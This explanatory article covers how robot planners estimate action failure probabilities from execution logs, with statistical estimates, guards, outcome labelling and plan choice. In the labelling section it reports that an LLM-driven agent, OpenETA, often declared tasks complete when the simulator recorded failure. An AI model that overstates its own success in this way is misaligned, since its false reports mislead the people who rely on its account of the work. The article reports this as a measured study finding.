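# Learning how often actions fail from records of past runs, and why preventing failures makes this harder

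## What is an action's failure probability, and what does an execution record hold?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from the current state of the world to a goal. *A review of machine learning for automated planning* (Jiménez, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2012) traces the field to the late 1950s. An early landmark was STRIPS, the planner written for the mobile robot Shakey. Classical planners like STRIPS assume that every action has the effects given in its description. Real robots drop things, miss doorways and run late, so a planner for a real robot also needs the probability that each action will fail.

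Engineers can seldom specify an action's failure probability in advance. One remedy is to have the robot keep a record of its runs and to estimate the probability by counting what happened. The estimate depends a good deal on what the record contains.

A kitchen robot, for example, can lift a cup by the rim or the handle, and its gripper may be wet or dry.

### Actions, bindings, plans and control rules

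An *action* is one step that a robot or software agent can carry out. Its description in a planner has a name, slots for its objects and settings, preconditions that must hold beforehand, and effects that should hold afterwards. For the kitchen robot, lift(cup, grip) might require an empty hand and a cup within reach, and its intended effect is that the hand holds the cup.

Filling the slots turns the general action into one the robot can perform, such as lift(mug-2, rim). Planning researchers call this step *variable instantiation*, or *binding*. A *plan* is a sequence of instantiated actions intended to reach a goal. For example, a plan might be to lift mug-2 by the rim, carry it to the table and set it down.

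A planner usually has to choose among many possible bindings and orders. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) describes how PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, does this with *control rules*. These are if-then rules, written by hand or learned, that apply when the planner picks a goal, an action or a binding. A select rule keeps the option it names and discards the rest. A reject rule discards one option, and a prefer rule only changes the order in which the planner considers the options. "If the gripper is wet, reject the rim" is a control rule for the kitchen robot. Veloso and colleagues warn that select and reject rules can discard the only solution. For example, if the cup has no handle, this rule leaves a robot with a wet gripper no way to lift it. A prefer rule would keep the rim available as a last resort.

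### What one log entry holds

An *execution record* is a log of past runs with one entry per attempt. Jiménez, Fernández and Borrajo (2013), in *Integrating Planning, Execution, and Learning to Improve Plan Execution*, give a clear version of the format in their system PELA, which plans, executes, and learns from the results. Each entry has three parts: the facts that held before the action, the action with its slots filled, and the class of outcome. An entry for the kitchen robot would look like this:

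(gripper wet, mug-2 on counter, mug-2 empty; lift(mug-2, rim); FAILURE)

PELA assigns the outcome class by comparing the state after the action with the state that the action's description predicts. If they match, PELA records SUCCESS. Otherwise, it runs the planner again from the new state. If the planner finds another route to the goal, PELA records FAILURE and the robot continues with the new plan. If it finds none, PELA records DEAD-END and the run stops.

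A mug that slips back onto the counter unharmed is a repairable failure, because the robot can try again. A mug that breaks is a dead end if the goal was to serve tea in that mug, but the failure is repairable if any mug will do and the cupboard holds another. The outcome class therefore depends partly on the goal, and anyone who reuses old entries for a new goal should check whether the labels still hold. It also depends partly on the information the planner has, since in PELA a state counts as a dead end when the planner can't find a plan that reaches the goal from it, even if one exists.

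PELA's example of a simulated car that may get a flat tyre on any drive shows why the third class matters. Of 226 drives to places with a spare tyre, 97 (43%) succeeded and 129 ended in a repairable failure. Of 126 drives to places without a spare, 62 (49%) succeeded and 64 ended in a dead end, with the car stranded for good. A log that recorded only success or failure would make the places without a spare look slightly better, because it would not separate dead ends from repairable failures.

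Some systems record the whole state after an action instead of a label. The 2012 review by Jiménez and colleagues treats this as the standard form of a learning example. A full state preserves more than a label, and one can always work out the label from it later. In the review's illustration, a robot hand that tries to take one block off another succeeds with probability 0.5, drops the block on the table with probability 0.3 and moves nothing with probability 0.2. The last two outcomes call for different next steps, but a label would record both only as failures.

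An execution record also needs a definition of one attempt. Many robots run on behaviour trees, a way of organising tasks that came from computer games, in which every action reports success, failure or "still running". *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes wrappers that change an action's report. One turns "still running" into failure after a set number of seconds. Another lets the action fail a fixed number of times and from then on reports failure without running it. A log built from those reports would contain failures of lifts that the robot never tried, and its failure rate would change whenever somebody adjusted the time limit. The log therefore has to record actual executions, with a rule for when each one ends.

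### Why "lifting fails 10% of the time" is incomplete

The *failure probability* of an action is the chance that the action, tried in a stated situation, does not have its intended effect. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) explains its planner using a robot that picks up a block successfully 95% of the time with a dry gripper and 50% of the time with a wet one. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If the gripper is dry in 70% of cases, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 81.5%.

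That average is wrong for both the dry gripper and the wet one. The planner needs the two separate rates to work out that it should dry the gripper first. In the example, drying works 80% of the time, which raises the chance of a dry gripper to 94% and the chance of a successful pickup to 92.3%.

Suppose the same two rates hold for lifting a cup by the rim. If the robot's gripper is wet on one lift in nine, lifting fails 10% of the time. If the robot is moved next to the sink, so that its gripper is wet half the time, lifting fails 27.5% of the time, although the robot's skill hasn't changed. The overall failure rate depends on conditions in the kitchen as well as on the action itself.

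The way of carrying out the action matters too. Let the handle be a little harder to grasp but less sensitive to water, with invented failure probabilities of 8% and 12%:

| Failure probability | Dry gripper | Wet gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Lift by the rim | 5% | 50% |
| Lift by the handle | 8% | 12% |

The rim is the better grip when the gripper is dry but much worse when it is wet. A planner can learn this only if each entry in the record includes both the grip and whether the gripper was wet or dry.

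Work on real robots supports this. Kazhoyan and Beetz (2018), in *Specializing Underdetermined Action Descriptions Through Plan Projection*, call the choice of an action's parameters crucial to whether a task succeeds. Their PR2, a two-armed research robot, did better at fetching and delivering objects when it chose these parameters carefully. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) expresses the same dependence as a formula, which splits the chance that a plan works into two factors. The first is the chance that the chosen steps would satisfy the instruction. The second is the chance that the robot can execute them, which depends on the starting state and on the parameters passed to each step. Only the second factor concerns failure in the sense used here. If a robot lifts a mug when its owner wanted a glass, it has made a planning mistake, but the lift is still recorded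 as a success.

The particular object can matter as well. *Machine Learning of Plan Robustness Knowledge About Instances*, an earlier paper on PELA, starts from the observation that classical planners treat all objects of one type as identical, though a plan may fail because of something special about one of them. If mug-2 has a greasy handle but the log records only "a mug", its failures will raise the estimated failure probability for every mug in the kitchen.

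An early illustration from a working robot is Xavier, which ran errands in an office building at Carnegie Mellon. Haigh (1998), in *Situation-Dependent Learning for Interleaved Planning and Robot Execution*, reports that between December 1995 and August 1997 it attempted 3,245 navigation requests and reached its destination in 3,060 of them, a failure rate of 5.7%. But the building's lobby was nearly impassable at coffee and lunch time, because it was full of tables that the robot's sonar could hardly detect and people who sometimes blocked it on purpose. Haigh objected that learning systems of the day gave each action a single average cost or probability. Her system looked for conditions, such as the hour, under which the cost changed, and turned them into rules. Under one sample rule, the robot rejects errands to a certain room before 11 in the morning and after 8 in the evening, when its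 occupant is out.

A record can separate only the situations it describes. If the robot has no sensor for water, "wet" never appears in an entry, and the planner has to use the 81.5% figure again.

### Failure with and without a guard

Robots usually act with a *guard*, which is anything that stops or alters an action expected to fail, such as a monitor, a fixed rule, or a person ready to stop the robot. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) describes a typical modern guard. While the robot works, a model periodically uses camera images to compare the scene with what should be happening under the plan, and it outputs a verdict with a confidence level. When the verdict is "failed" and the confidence is high enough, the system halts the robot, and a second model works out the cause and where to resume.

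With a guard in place, an action has two failure rates. The *unassisted failure rate* is how often the action would fail without the guard. The *guarded failure rate* is how often it fails with the guard working, and this is the rate found in a protected robot's record. Suppose the kitchen robot lifts a cup by the rim a hundred times with a wet gripper. Fifty of these lifts would fail unassisted, but a monitor that detects slipping and tightens the grip prevents forty of the failures. The log contains the other ten, so the guarded rate is 10%.

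Which rate a planner needs depends on the decision. To choose between two plans for this evening, with the monitor running, it needs the guarded rates, because they describe what will happen under those conditions. It needs the unassisted rate when the decision involves the guard itself, such as whether to ask a person to watch this step, whether to send the robot somewhere the monitor does not work, or whether the monitor is worth its cost. In the example, the monitor prevents forty failures per hundred lifts, a figure that can only be found by comparing the two rates. A planner that used the 10% rate for an unmonitored kitchen would underestimate the failure probability by a factor of five.

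Guards that halt an action make failures harder to count. Say the guard stops 45 of the hundred lifts before the cup leaves the counter, and ten of the other 55 fail. The failure rate is 18% counting only the lifts that went ahead, and 10% if the stopped lifts count as harmless. It is 55% if they count as failures, which is how PELA's test would class them, since the hand does not hold the cup. None of these is the unassisted rate, so a useful entry records whether a guard intervened and what it did, and whoever uses the log can then choose how to count the stopped lifts.

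The boundary between an action and its guard is not always obvious. Xavier's software included obstacle avoidance and emergency reactions to bumps, and Haigh's figures are for the robot with both active. The 5.7% is a guarded rate if those layers count as guards, but it can be called unassisted if avoiding obstacles is simply part of driving down a corridor. Either classification is defensible as long as it is noted in the record.

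### Estimating a rate and detecting a failure

A failure probability describes how often an action fails over many attempts, and a planner uses it before the robot moves. Much recent robotics work on failure is instead about detecting when a single attempt goes wrong, usually while it is under way.

The share of failures that a detector predicts can look like a failure probability. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a detector that raises an alarm only when the camera images look unfamiliar and the robot's proposed movements are unusually uncertain. It predicted 91% of the failures in its tests, but it could do so whether the robot fails on every second attempt or on one in a thousand.

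*ReAP* (2026) comes closer to a probability, because it scores the risk of the movements the robot is about to make as well as the risk in the current scene. But in training, the target score is 0 at every moment of a successful run, while in a failed run it climbs steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so it is about 0.5 halfway through. The score therefore mixes the chance of failure with how far the run has gone. This is reasonable for an alarm, but it would cause errors in a planner that used the score as a frequency.

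The two tasks also need different data. *RAFAIL* (2026) uses successful demonstrations to identify which relationships between objects matter at each stage of a task, then monitors them. On three real manipulation tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4% (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged), against 65.2% for the best alternative tested. Demonstrations selected because they succeeded can be used to teach a robot what a good lift looks like, but not to estimate how often lifts fail.

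Estimating failure rates can depend on failure detection, because on an autonomous robot a detector often records the outcome in each log entry. The detector's errors then affect the estimated rate. Suppose a detector is right 73.4% of the time on both failures and successes, and an action really fails in 5% of attempts. The log will show failures in about 29% of attempts, and most of these will be false alarms. *RAFAIL* was not built for labelling logs, and this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that for rare failures the quality of the labels may matter more than the number of entries.

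### The conflict

Estimating an action's failure probability requires failures in the record, but the estimate is meant to prevent them. PELA, for instance, gives an infinite cost to any action it predicts may lead to a dead end, so the planner stops choosing that action. The record then gains few or no entries that could show whether the prediction was right.

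## How are failure probabilities calculated from past runs?

The simplest estimate of a failure probability is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Suppose for now that the kitchen robot's record is complete, with no guard at work and a correct label on every entry. If the robot has lifted cups by the handle 20 times and failed twice, the raw failure rate is 2/20, or 10%.

### Counts and their uncertainty

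Raw failure rates are unreliable when there are few past runs and undefined when there are none. After one lift, the rate is 0% if the lift succeeded and 100% if it failed, so a planner that relied on it would treat the action as either perfectly safe or useless.

The *Laplace estimate* avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The failure probability becomes (failures + 1) / (attempts + 2). For the handle lifts, that is 3/22, or 13.6%. An action the robot has never tried gets a failure probability of 50%, and one success lowers this to 33%. The imaginary attempts matter less as the record grows. With 20 failures in 200 lifts, the estimate is 10.4%.

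Neither number includes a measure of its uncertainty, and two failures in 20 lifts are consistent with a wide range of true failure rates. A robot with a true failure rate of 5% would have two or more failures in 20 lifts about a quarter of the time, and one with a rate of 25% would have two or fewer about 9% of the time.

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over failure probabilities from 0 to 1 that is higher where the probability is more plausible. Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape. Its height at failure probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). When a = b = 1, the curve is flat. This is the uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible before the first lift.

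Each run then updates the curve by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the height at p by the probability of the observed outcome if the failure rate is p. A failure has probability p, so it adds one to the exponent of p and turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a+1, b). A success has probability 1−p, so it turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b+1). Updating therefore only requires counting failures and successes. After two failures and 18 successes, in any order, the flat curve becomes Beta(3, 19). Its mean is 3/22, the Laplace estimate, and its peak is at 2/20, the raw rate.

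The middle 95% of the curve runs from about 3% to about 30%. A failure on the next lift would raise the mean from 13.6% to 17.4%, and a success would lower it to 13.0%. With ten times as much data, 20 failures in 200 lifts, that range would be about a third as wide, from roughly 7% to 15%.

These intervals assume that every lift had the same failure probability and that the outcomes were independent. Robot lifts often violate the second assumption. If somebody knocks the camera out of alignment, several lifts in a row will fail for the same reason, and 20 entries will then contain less information than the formula assumes.

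### Making the estimate depend on the situation

Lifts don't all have the same failure probability either, as the example of the wet and dry grippers showed. Counting each situation separately allows for this, but leaves fewer lifts for each estimate. Suppose the gripper was dry in 15 of the 20 handle lifts and wet in five, with one failure in each group. The Laplace estimates are 11.8% for dry and 28.6% for wet, but the 95% intervals are about 2% to 30% and 4% to 64%, so we can't conclude from the record that water makes any difference. Five yes-or-no features would give 32 situations, more than the number of lifts. A learner therefore has to decide which features matter and pool the entries that differ only in the others. PELA does this by growing decision trees, and other systems learn rules.

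Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling developed a rule format used in several later robots. A rule has an action, the conditions under which it applies, and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The action is written with variables in place of particular objects, so a trial with one object also counts as evidence about similar ones. In *Planning Surface Cleaning Tasks by Learning Uncertain Drag Actions Outcomes*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras describe a robot that pushes lentils off a table with a cloth. When it pushes a compact, medium-sized patch towards the container, the patch disappears with probability 0.4, shrinks with probability 0.3, and shrinks and scatters with probability 0.2. The remaining 0.1 is assigned to "noise", meaning any result the rule doesn't list. Learning such rules from scratch requires finding the conditions and outcomes as well as the probabilities. Martínez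 and colleagues object that this takes several samples of each action before the rules are useful.

Their own robot, built at the IRI institute in Barcelona and described in 2013, learns only the numbers. People write the conditions and outcomes by hand, and the robot adjusts the probabilities while it cleans. It starts from the *m-estimate*, a general form of the Laplace estimate:

P = (good + m × P₀) / (attempts + m)

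Here "good" is the number of attempts that had the outcome in question, P₀ is the probability assumed beforehand, and m is the number of imaginary attempts behind that assumption. With m = 2 and P₀ = 0.5 this is the Laplace estimate. A small m lets a few unlucky trials mislead the robot, while a large one makes it learn slowly. The Barcelona team therefore replaced m with m divided by the square root of the number of attempts, so that the assumption loses weight as evidence arrives. They set m to 10 and started every rule with probability 1 for its best outcome. For an action that really works half the time, the estimates of success would develop like this:

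| Record | Raw rate | m-estimate | Decreasing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 good in 4 | 50% | 86% | 78% |
| 6 good in 12 | 50% | 73% | 60% |
| 24 good in 48 | 50% | 59% | 51% |

Both versions of the m-estimate understate the failure probability at first, but the decreasing one corrects itself sooner. In the experiments, it also led to faster cleaning after fewer rounds than the ordinary one. The team repeated the test four times, with 30 lentils on the table, and averaged the results. *Planning robot manipulation to clean planar surfaces*, a longer paper by Martínez, Alenyà and Torras on the same robot, reports that the robot doubled its performance with a new grasp of the cloth after a few rounds of cleaning.

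Those results show that rough probabilities can improve a plan quickly, but they don't show that the probabilities were accurate. The robot stops updating an action after 12 trials, because checking each result means moving the arm out of the camera's view. Hoeffding's inequality, the formula suggested for choosing such a cut-off, gives the number of trials needed to keep an observed rate within a chosen distance of the true one. At 95% confidence, 12 trials guarantee an error of no more than 39 percentage points, and reducing that limit to 10 points takes 185 trials. The inequality covers the worst case and typical errors are smaller, but for an action that works half the time, the standard error after 12 trials is still 14 points. That may be good enough for choosing between two ways of pushing lentils, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a robot may carry boiling water.

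Karapinar, Sariel-Talay and colleagues at Istanbul Technical University took on the harder task of learning the conditions under which actions fail. In *Learning Guided Planning for Robust Task Execution in Cognitive Robotics*, they used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for if-then rules that match the failures in a record but not the successes. Their wheeled robot tried to pick up each of eight objects five times and had trouble with two of them, a red cylindrical box and an orange bowling pin. From this the program derived the rules "picking up a red box fails safely" and "picking up an orange pin fails unsafely". A safe failure leaves the world as it was, while an unsafe one causes damage or danger, or leaves the robot unable to tell whether it has. An unsafe failure need not be a dead end in PELA's sense, since a robot that breaks a saucer while fetching a mug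 can still serve the tea.

Both rules use colour in place of the real causes, which the robot could not observe. The red box had a dent that interfered with the robot's sonar, and the vision software sometimes mistook the orange pin for the green one. The rules would work as long as the robot met the same box and pin, but they would be wrong about a new red box without a dent.

The group also showed how background knowledge can make a rule more general. Suppose a robot fails to put a block on a stack of two others. Without background knowledge, the rule would mention the particular blocks and which one stood on which. If the robot has a definition of a tower of height n, the program can express the failure as "stacking on a tower of two fails", which applies to any blocks. If stacking later fails at height three but works at height two, the program revises the rule.

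In 2015 the same laboratory added probabilities to its rules. *Robots Avoid Potential Failures through Experience-based Probabilistic Planning* (Kapotoglu, Koc and Sariel) calculates a rule's failure probability by dividing the failures the rule covers by all the attempts it covers. One sample rule gives green cylindrical objects a 22% chance of failure at pick-up. These raw rates have the weakness already described. In the paper's example, two failed attempts on bowling pins produce a rule that pins fail with probability 1, while the Laplace estimate would be 75%. One successful attempt on a ball produces a rule that balls succeed with probability 1, while the Laplace estimate would give them a 33% chance of failing.

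The robot normally succeeded in 96% of its pick-ups, so to test the system, experimenters caused failures by snatching bowling pins away during 67% of attempts to pick them up. They repeated each scenario three times. The program learned the rule "picking up a bowling pin fails" with probability 0.67. This shows that the method can recover a large pattern introduced on purpose, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find the faint, irregular patterns in a robot's ordinary failures.

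A program that searches for rules by trying many conditions will also find some that fit the failures by luck. Suppose all eight objects in the earlier experiment had the same 10% chance of failing at each attempt. With five attempts per object, there is a 49% chance that at least one object fails two or more times, giving it a failure rate of 40% or higher. A rule learner could then wrongly attribute those failures to the object's colour or shape. The usual protection is to test a new rule on attempts that were not used to find it.

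Some influences on failure are continuous and hard to express as logical conditions. For example, whether a gripper closes on a drawer handle depends on its position to the centimetre. *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models* (Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer, 2021) combines logical relations with a statistical method called a *Gaussian process*. The relations, such as "not above the handle", rule out whole regions, and the Gaussian process predicts the chance of success in the rest. It estimates the value at an untried point from the results at nearby points, and its uncertainty grows with the distance from them. The robot draws candidate positions from the Gaussian process until one satisfies all the relations.

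The team had a Toyota service robot try 100 grasps at random positions around a handle, some of them deliberately too far away, and 84 failed. For each failure, a program moved the position slightly in various directions until one of the relations no longer held. If a small move upwards broke "not above the handle", the program treated the grasp as probably too high. It then moved the position the opposite way and added the result to the data as an imaginary success. The team trained new models on only the failed grasps and their corrected versions. The robot succeeded in 37 of 60 new grasps when the corrections were small, and in 22 of 60 when they were larger.

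This is good evidence that failures contain information about how to succeed. The corrected record is a more doubtful source of probabilities, because nobody carried out the corrected grasps and the model assumed they were certain to succeed. Even with the better model, the robot failed in 38% of its grasps, which suggests that this assumption was too optimistic. A planner could use such a model to choose where to grasp, but somebody would have to compare its output with the results of real grasps before using it as a failure probability.

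### Labelling the outcomes

All of these calculations need correct labels, and a system that grades its own work can get them badly wrong. In *RoboRSI*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied robot agents driven by a large language model that calls software tools for seeing, grasping and moving. They used fixed rules to sort 5,008 failed simulation episodes into categories, based on the results that the tools returned and the simulator's final verdict. If a tool reported an empty grasp, a dropped object, a rejected release or an unreachable target, the last such report determines the category. If the agent declared success but the simulator recorded a failure, the episode is a "premature completion". If the agent used up its allowed steps, the label is "budget exhausted". Episodes that fit none of the rules stay unlabelled.

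Premature completions made up 66% of the failures of an agent called OpenETA on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with altered objects, positions and instructions. OpenETA actually failed in 369 of 600 episodes, or 61.5%, and about 244 of those failures were premature completions. A log based on the agent's own declarations would have shown a failure rate of about 21%, assuming the agent also declared success whenever it did succeed. OpenETA's declarations of success were right only about half the time.

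The difference arises because OpenETA stopped when a tool reported that the gripper had released the object, while RoboRSI looks again after the last action and checks whether the object is where it should be. Premature completions still made up 10% of RoboRSI's failures on the same tasks, so a failure rate calculated from its own declarations would have been about 45%, when the true rate was 50.5%. In both cases, the simulator determined whether the task had succeeded. A robot in a real kitchen has no simulator to check its results, and in RoboRSI's physical trials, people confirmed each placement.

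Wrong labels also make *calibration*, the usual check on a probability estimate, unreliable. An estimator is well calibrated if about 10% of the attempts it gives a 10% chance of failure do fail. An estimator trained on OpenETA's declarations could predict failure 21% of the time, agree perfectly with later declarations, and still miss two thirds of the real failures. Calibration is only meaningful when measured against independently checked outcomes.

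The 5,008 labels describe whole episodes, and an episode can succeed even if individual actions in it fail. Wen and colleagues examined 209 cases from LIBERO-PRO in which every system they compared had at least one execution failure. RoboRSI still finished 67% of them successfully, and OpenETA 55%. Counting failed grasps only in failed episodes would miss those that failed and then worked on a second try. The failure categories can show what share of failed episodes ended with a grasping problem, but calculating the probability that a grasp fails requires the total number of grasps.

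### Assigning the blame

When a plan has several levels, correctly labeling the whole plan as failed doesn't identify which part failed. The simplest case is a sequence, where a step should be recorded as not attempted if an earlier failure kept it from starting properly. Suppose the kitchen robot runs "lift, carry, set down" 100 times. The lift fails in ten runs, and carrying fails in five of the other 90, so the failure probability of carrying is 5/90, or 5.6%. Counting every run in which the cup didn't reach the table as a carrying failure would give 15%.

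Choices at different levels are harder to separate. This problem has received particular attention in research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which keep a library of plans for each goal. A plan can set subgoals, and the agent picks another plan for each subgoal. Suppose the plan "serve tea" has the subgoal "fetch a cup", for which the library offers three plans, and only one of them works in this kitchen. If the agent first chooses among the three at random, "serve tea" will fail about 20 times in the first 30 runs. Its Laplace estimate of failure is then 66%, although there is nothing wrong with the plan, and the agent may give up on serving tea. Even if the agent keeps trying, finds the right way to fetch a cup and succeeds in all of the next 30 runs, the estimate will still be 34%.

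One answer is to wait until the choices below an upper plan have settled before updating that plan's record. This keeps failures caused by poor choices below out of the record, but it delays learning at the top, and the delay can be long in a deep plan library. Another is to count every failure at every level from the start, but give the resulting estimate little influence until the agent has tried enough of the combinations underneath. Singh, Sardina and colleagues take an approach of the second kind in *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, using a confidence measure to set how far the agent relies on what it has learned. The measure can fall as well as rise, so the agent can start learning afresh when its environment changes. They demonstrated the approach on an energy management controller.

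A system that can check each step separately can look directly for the source of a failure. RoboRSI gives every task and skill a *postcondition*, a statement that should be true once the step is complete. After a failed run, a reviewing program goes through the steps in the order they finished, starting with the most basic ones, and attributes the failure to the earliest step whose postcondition does not hold. In one physical run, the robot held a wrapper over the correct bin and never let go. The trace showed that the problem began with the movement to a viewing position, not with the release. The arm had reached the position, but the motion software reported a miss, and the fallback routine used up its allowed attempts. After that part of the skill was revised, the next placement succeeded.

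Wen and colleagues also compared this method with one that proposed repairs without first locating the source of the failure. Both started from the same failed simulated task. The structured method changed 50 lines of code and then succeeded in both test runs. Two attempts at direct repair changed 104 and 63 lines, and each succeeded in only one of two test runs. The comparison illustrates the idea more than it proves it, because it covers only one failure.

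When used to fill in a record, the rule can attribute a failure only to a step that has a working check, so an error at any other step will appear against a later one. Taken literally, it would also attribute a failure to a first grasp that failed harmlessly before a second one succeeded. It can also give a different result from the rules used to sort the 5,008 episodes, which go by the last explicit failure. An episode that began with a misjudged position and ended with a rejected release would count as a release failure in the statistics and as a positioning failure in the repairs. The earlier failure is usually the better one to use for estimating the failure probability of single actions, because the later steps started from a situation that was already wrong.

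### Records that go out of date

Even a well-labelled record can become outdated, because robots, rooms and software change. The cleaning robot's action for joining two patches of lentils worked well with one grasp of the cloth and badly with another, so trials with yesterday's grasp could give a misleading estimate today. A rule that has stopped updating after 12 trials will not reflect such a change unless somebody restarts the learning.

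A common remedy is *discounting*, which gives old entries less weight than new ones. Before each new attempt, the program multiplies its tallies of failures and successes by a number slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.95, an entry keeps 36% of its weight after 20 more attempts and 5% after 60. Suppose the robot has failed in ten of 100 lifts of cups by the handle. A worn gripper pad then raises the true failure probability to 40%, and the robot fails in eight of the next 20 lifts. Plain counting gives 18/120, or 15%. If the failures are spread evenly, discounting gives about 29%, which is much closer to the true 40%.

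Giving older attempts less weight limits how precise the estimates can become. With a factor of 0.95, the weights never add up to more than 20 attempts, however long the robot works, so its estimates stay about as uncertain as the 3% to 30% interval from the first 20 lifts. This method suits failures that are common and change quickly. It works poorly for rare failures, because each one will have lost almost all its weight before the next occurs.

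If the cause of a change is visible, recording it is better than forgetting old runs. An entry that includes how the robot was grasping the cloth remains valid for that grasp, so the robot can use it again later. Entries should include the software version for the same reason. RoboRSI developed its skills for tidying a household floor over 104 physical runs, revising the code between runs when this seemed necessary. Wen and colleagues describe these runs as the history of a changing system, not as repeated trials of a fixed one. Dividing the failures by 104 would mix results from different versions of the code and would not measure the failure rate of any one version.

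Sometimes the probabilities are up to date but the description of the action is wrong. The "noise" outcome in the cleaning robot's rules can reveal this. Its probability rises each time a result matches none of the listed outcomes, and if it keeps rising, the rule probably lacks an outcome or a condition. Martínez and colleagues propose that once the robot has enough experience, a learner like the one Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling developed could use the record to rewrite the rules.

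People can also make such revisions. An earlier version of the handle-grasping model had no relation for distance, so its diagnosis program could not detect that the robot had closed its gripper too far from the drawer. Mitrevski and colleagues added this relation. Excessive distance was the most common cause in their record, accounting for 69 of the 163 causes they had identified by hand in the 84 failed grasps.

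## How does a planner use the probabilities, and do they improve its plans?

A planner can use estimated probabilities to compare whole plans, to write control rules, and to choose the objects and settings for each action. Learned probabilities have helped most in tests where a wrong step could permanently end the run. Where failures were easy to repair, the extra information sometimes slowed the planner down and reduced the number of problems it solved.

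### Comparing whole plans

If a plan works only when every step works, its chance of success is the product of its steps' chances of success. Suppose the kitchen robot can serve tea with two actions that each succeed 80% of the time, or with three actions that each succeed 90% of the time. The first plan succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. The longer plan is more likely to succeed, but a classical planner, which assumes that every action works, would normally pick the shorter one.

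Most planners minimise a sum, such as the number of steps, and handle products badly. Jiménez and colleagues found that asking a planner to maximise the product directly gave poor plans and long computing times. Their remedy was to use logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Each action gets a cost, which they call its *fragility*:

fragility = −ln(probability of success)

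An action that always works has zero fragility, and fragility grows without limit as the probability of success approaches zero. An 80% action has a fragility of 0.223 and a 90% action has 0.105, so a plan with two 80% actions totals 0.446 and a plan with three 90% actions totals 0.316. The plan with the lowest total fragility is always the one whose success probabilities have the highest product.

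Adding up the probabilities themselves would give wrong answers. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* illustrates this with two ten-step plans. In the first, nine steps are certain to work and one is certain to fail, so the probabilities add up to 9 but the plan can't succeed. In the second, each step has a 0.9 chance of working, so the probabilities also add up to 9, but the plan succeeds about 35% of the time.

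The product rule is exact if each factor is the chance that a step works given that all the earlier steps have worked. A planner rarely has that figure, so it uses the estimate for the action in the state it expects to reach. This assumes that the steps' outcomes are independent once the state is known. A hidden common cause breaks the assumption. Suppose the gripper pad is fresh on half of all days, when every action works, and worn on the other half, when each action works 60% of the time. Each action still succeeds 80% of the time overall, but a two-step plan succeeds in 68% of runs rather than the 64% that the product rule gives, because failures are concentrated on the days when the pad is worn.

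The best plan can also change if the robot can retry failed steps. If failures are harmless and the robot can repeat a step until it works, both plans eventually succeed, so the better plan is the faster one. An action with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so the two-step plan takes 2/0.8 = 2.5 attempts and the three-step plan takes 3/0.9 = 3.3, which makes the shorter plan faster. However, the shorter plan has more failures per run, 0.5 on average against 0.33. If cleaning up after a failure takes as long as five actions, the two plans take equally long, and if it takes longer than that, the three-step plan is faster. A planner therefore needs to account for the consequences of a failure as well as its probability.

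### Plans with a second option

Behaviour trees, the task structures that many robots run on, can include a second option in the plan itself. A *sequence* runs its actions in order and fails as soon as one of them fails. A *fallback* tries its actions in order until one of them works. Colledanchise and Ögren give the formulas for combining success probabilities:

- Sequence: P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ
- Fallback: P = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ)

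In the invented figures for the kitchen robot with a wet gripper, lifting a cup by the handle fails 12% of the time and lifting it by the rim fails 50%. A fallback with both grips fails only when both lifts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.12 × 0.5, or 94%. By this formula, the order of the grips doesn't change the probability of success, but it does change the average number of lifts, which is 1.12 starting with the handle and 1.5 starting with the rim. Colledanchise and Ögren accordingly discuss fallbacks that begin with the action most likely to succeed in the current situation.

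Their formulas assume that the robot tries each action only once, so they don't cover a robot that drops a cup halfway to the table and picks it up again. Hidden common causes matter here too, because they make the formula overestimate how often a fallback works. For two actions that each work 80% of the time, the formula gives 96%, but with the gripper pad from the earlier example the fallback works only 92% of the time, so it fails twice as often. A fallback helps most when its options fail for different reasons. Changing the grip, for example, won't help if the camera can't find the cup.

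Choosing the action with the best estimate also affects what the robot learns. Colledanchise and Ögren point out that if the first action a robot tries works well, the robot may keep choosing it and never discover that the alternative is better. In a fallback, the robot tries the second option only after the first has failed. If it has tried the rim only on cups it has just failed to lift by the handle, the rim's record may contain an unusually large share of awkward cups, making the rim look less reliable than it is.

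### Turning estimates into control rules

A planner can also use a failure rate to decide which options to consider. ROGUE, which planned errands for the office robot Xavier, learned control rules of this kind for the PRODIGY planner. *Planning, Execution and Learning in a Robotic Agent* (Haigh and Veloso, 1998) describes how ROGUE planned and carried out several errands at once while new requests kept arriving.

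Whenever an action such as collecting or delivering an item succeeds or fails, ROGUE logs a score of 0 for success or 1 for failure, along with features of the situation, including the time, the date, the room, the user, the type of errand and the robot's sonar readings. A program then builds a *regression tree* from these entries. It splits them by the feature that best separates high scores from low ones, splits the resulting groups again, and then prunes branches that add little. The average score in each final group, or leaf, is a raw failure rate. In *Learning Situation-Dependent Rules*, Haigh and Veloso (1999) call what the planner gets from this process "situation-dependent rules".

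Each leaf becomes one rule, and the tests on the way to the leaf become its conditions. In Haigh's thesis, the failure rate determines the type of rule:

| Failure rate in the leaf | Rule for PRODIGY |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Select this option |
| 25% to 50% | Prefer this option |
| 50% to 75% | Prefer other options |
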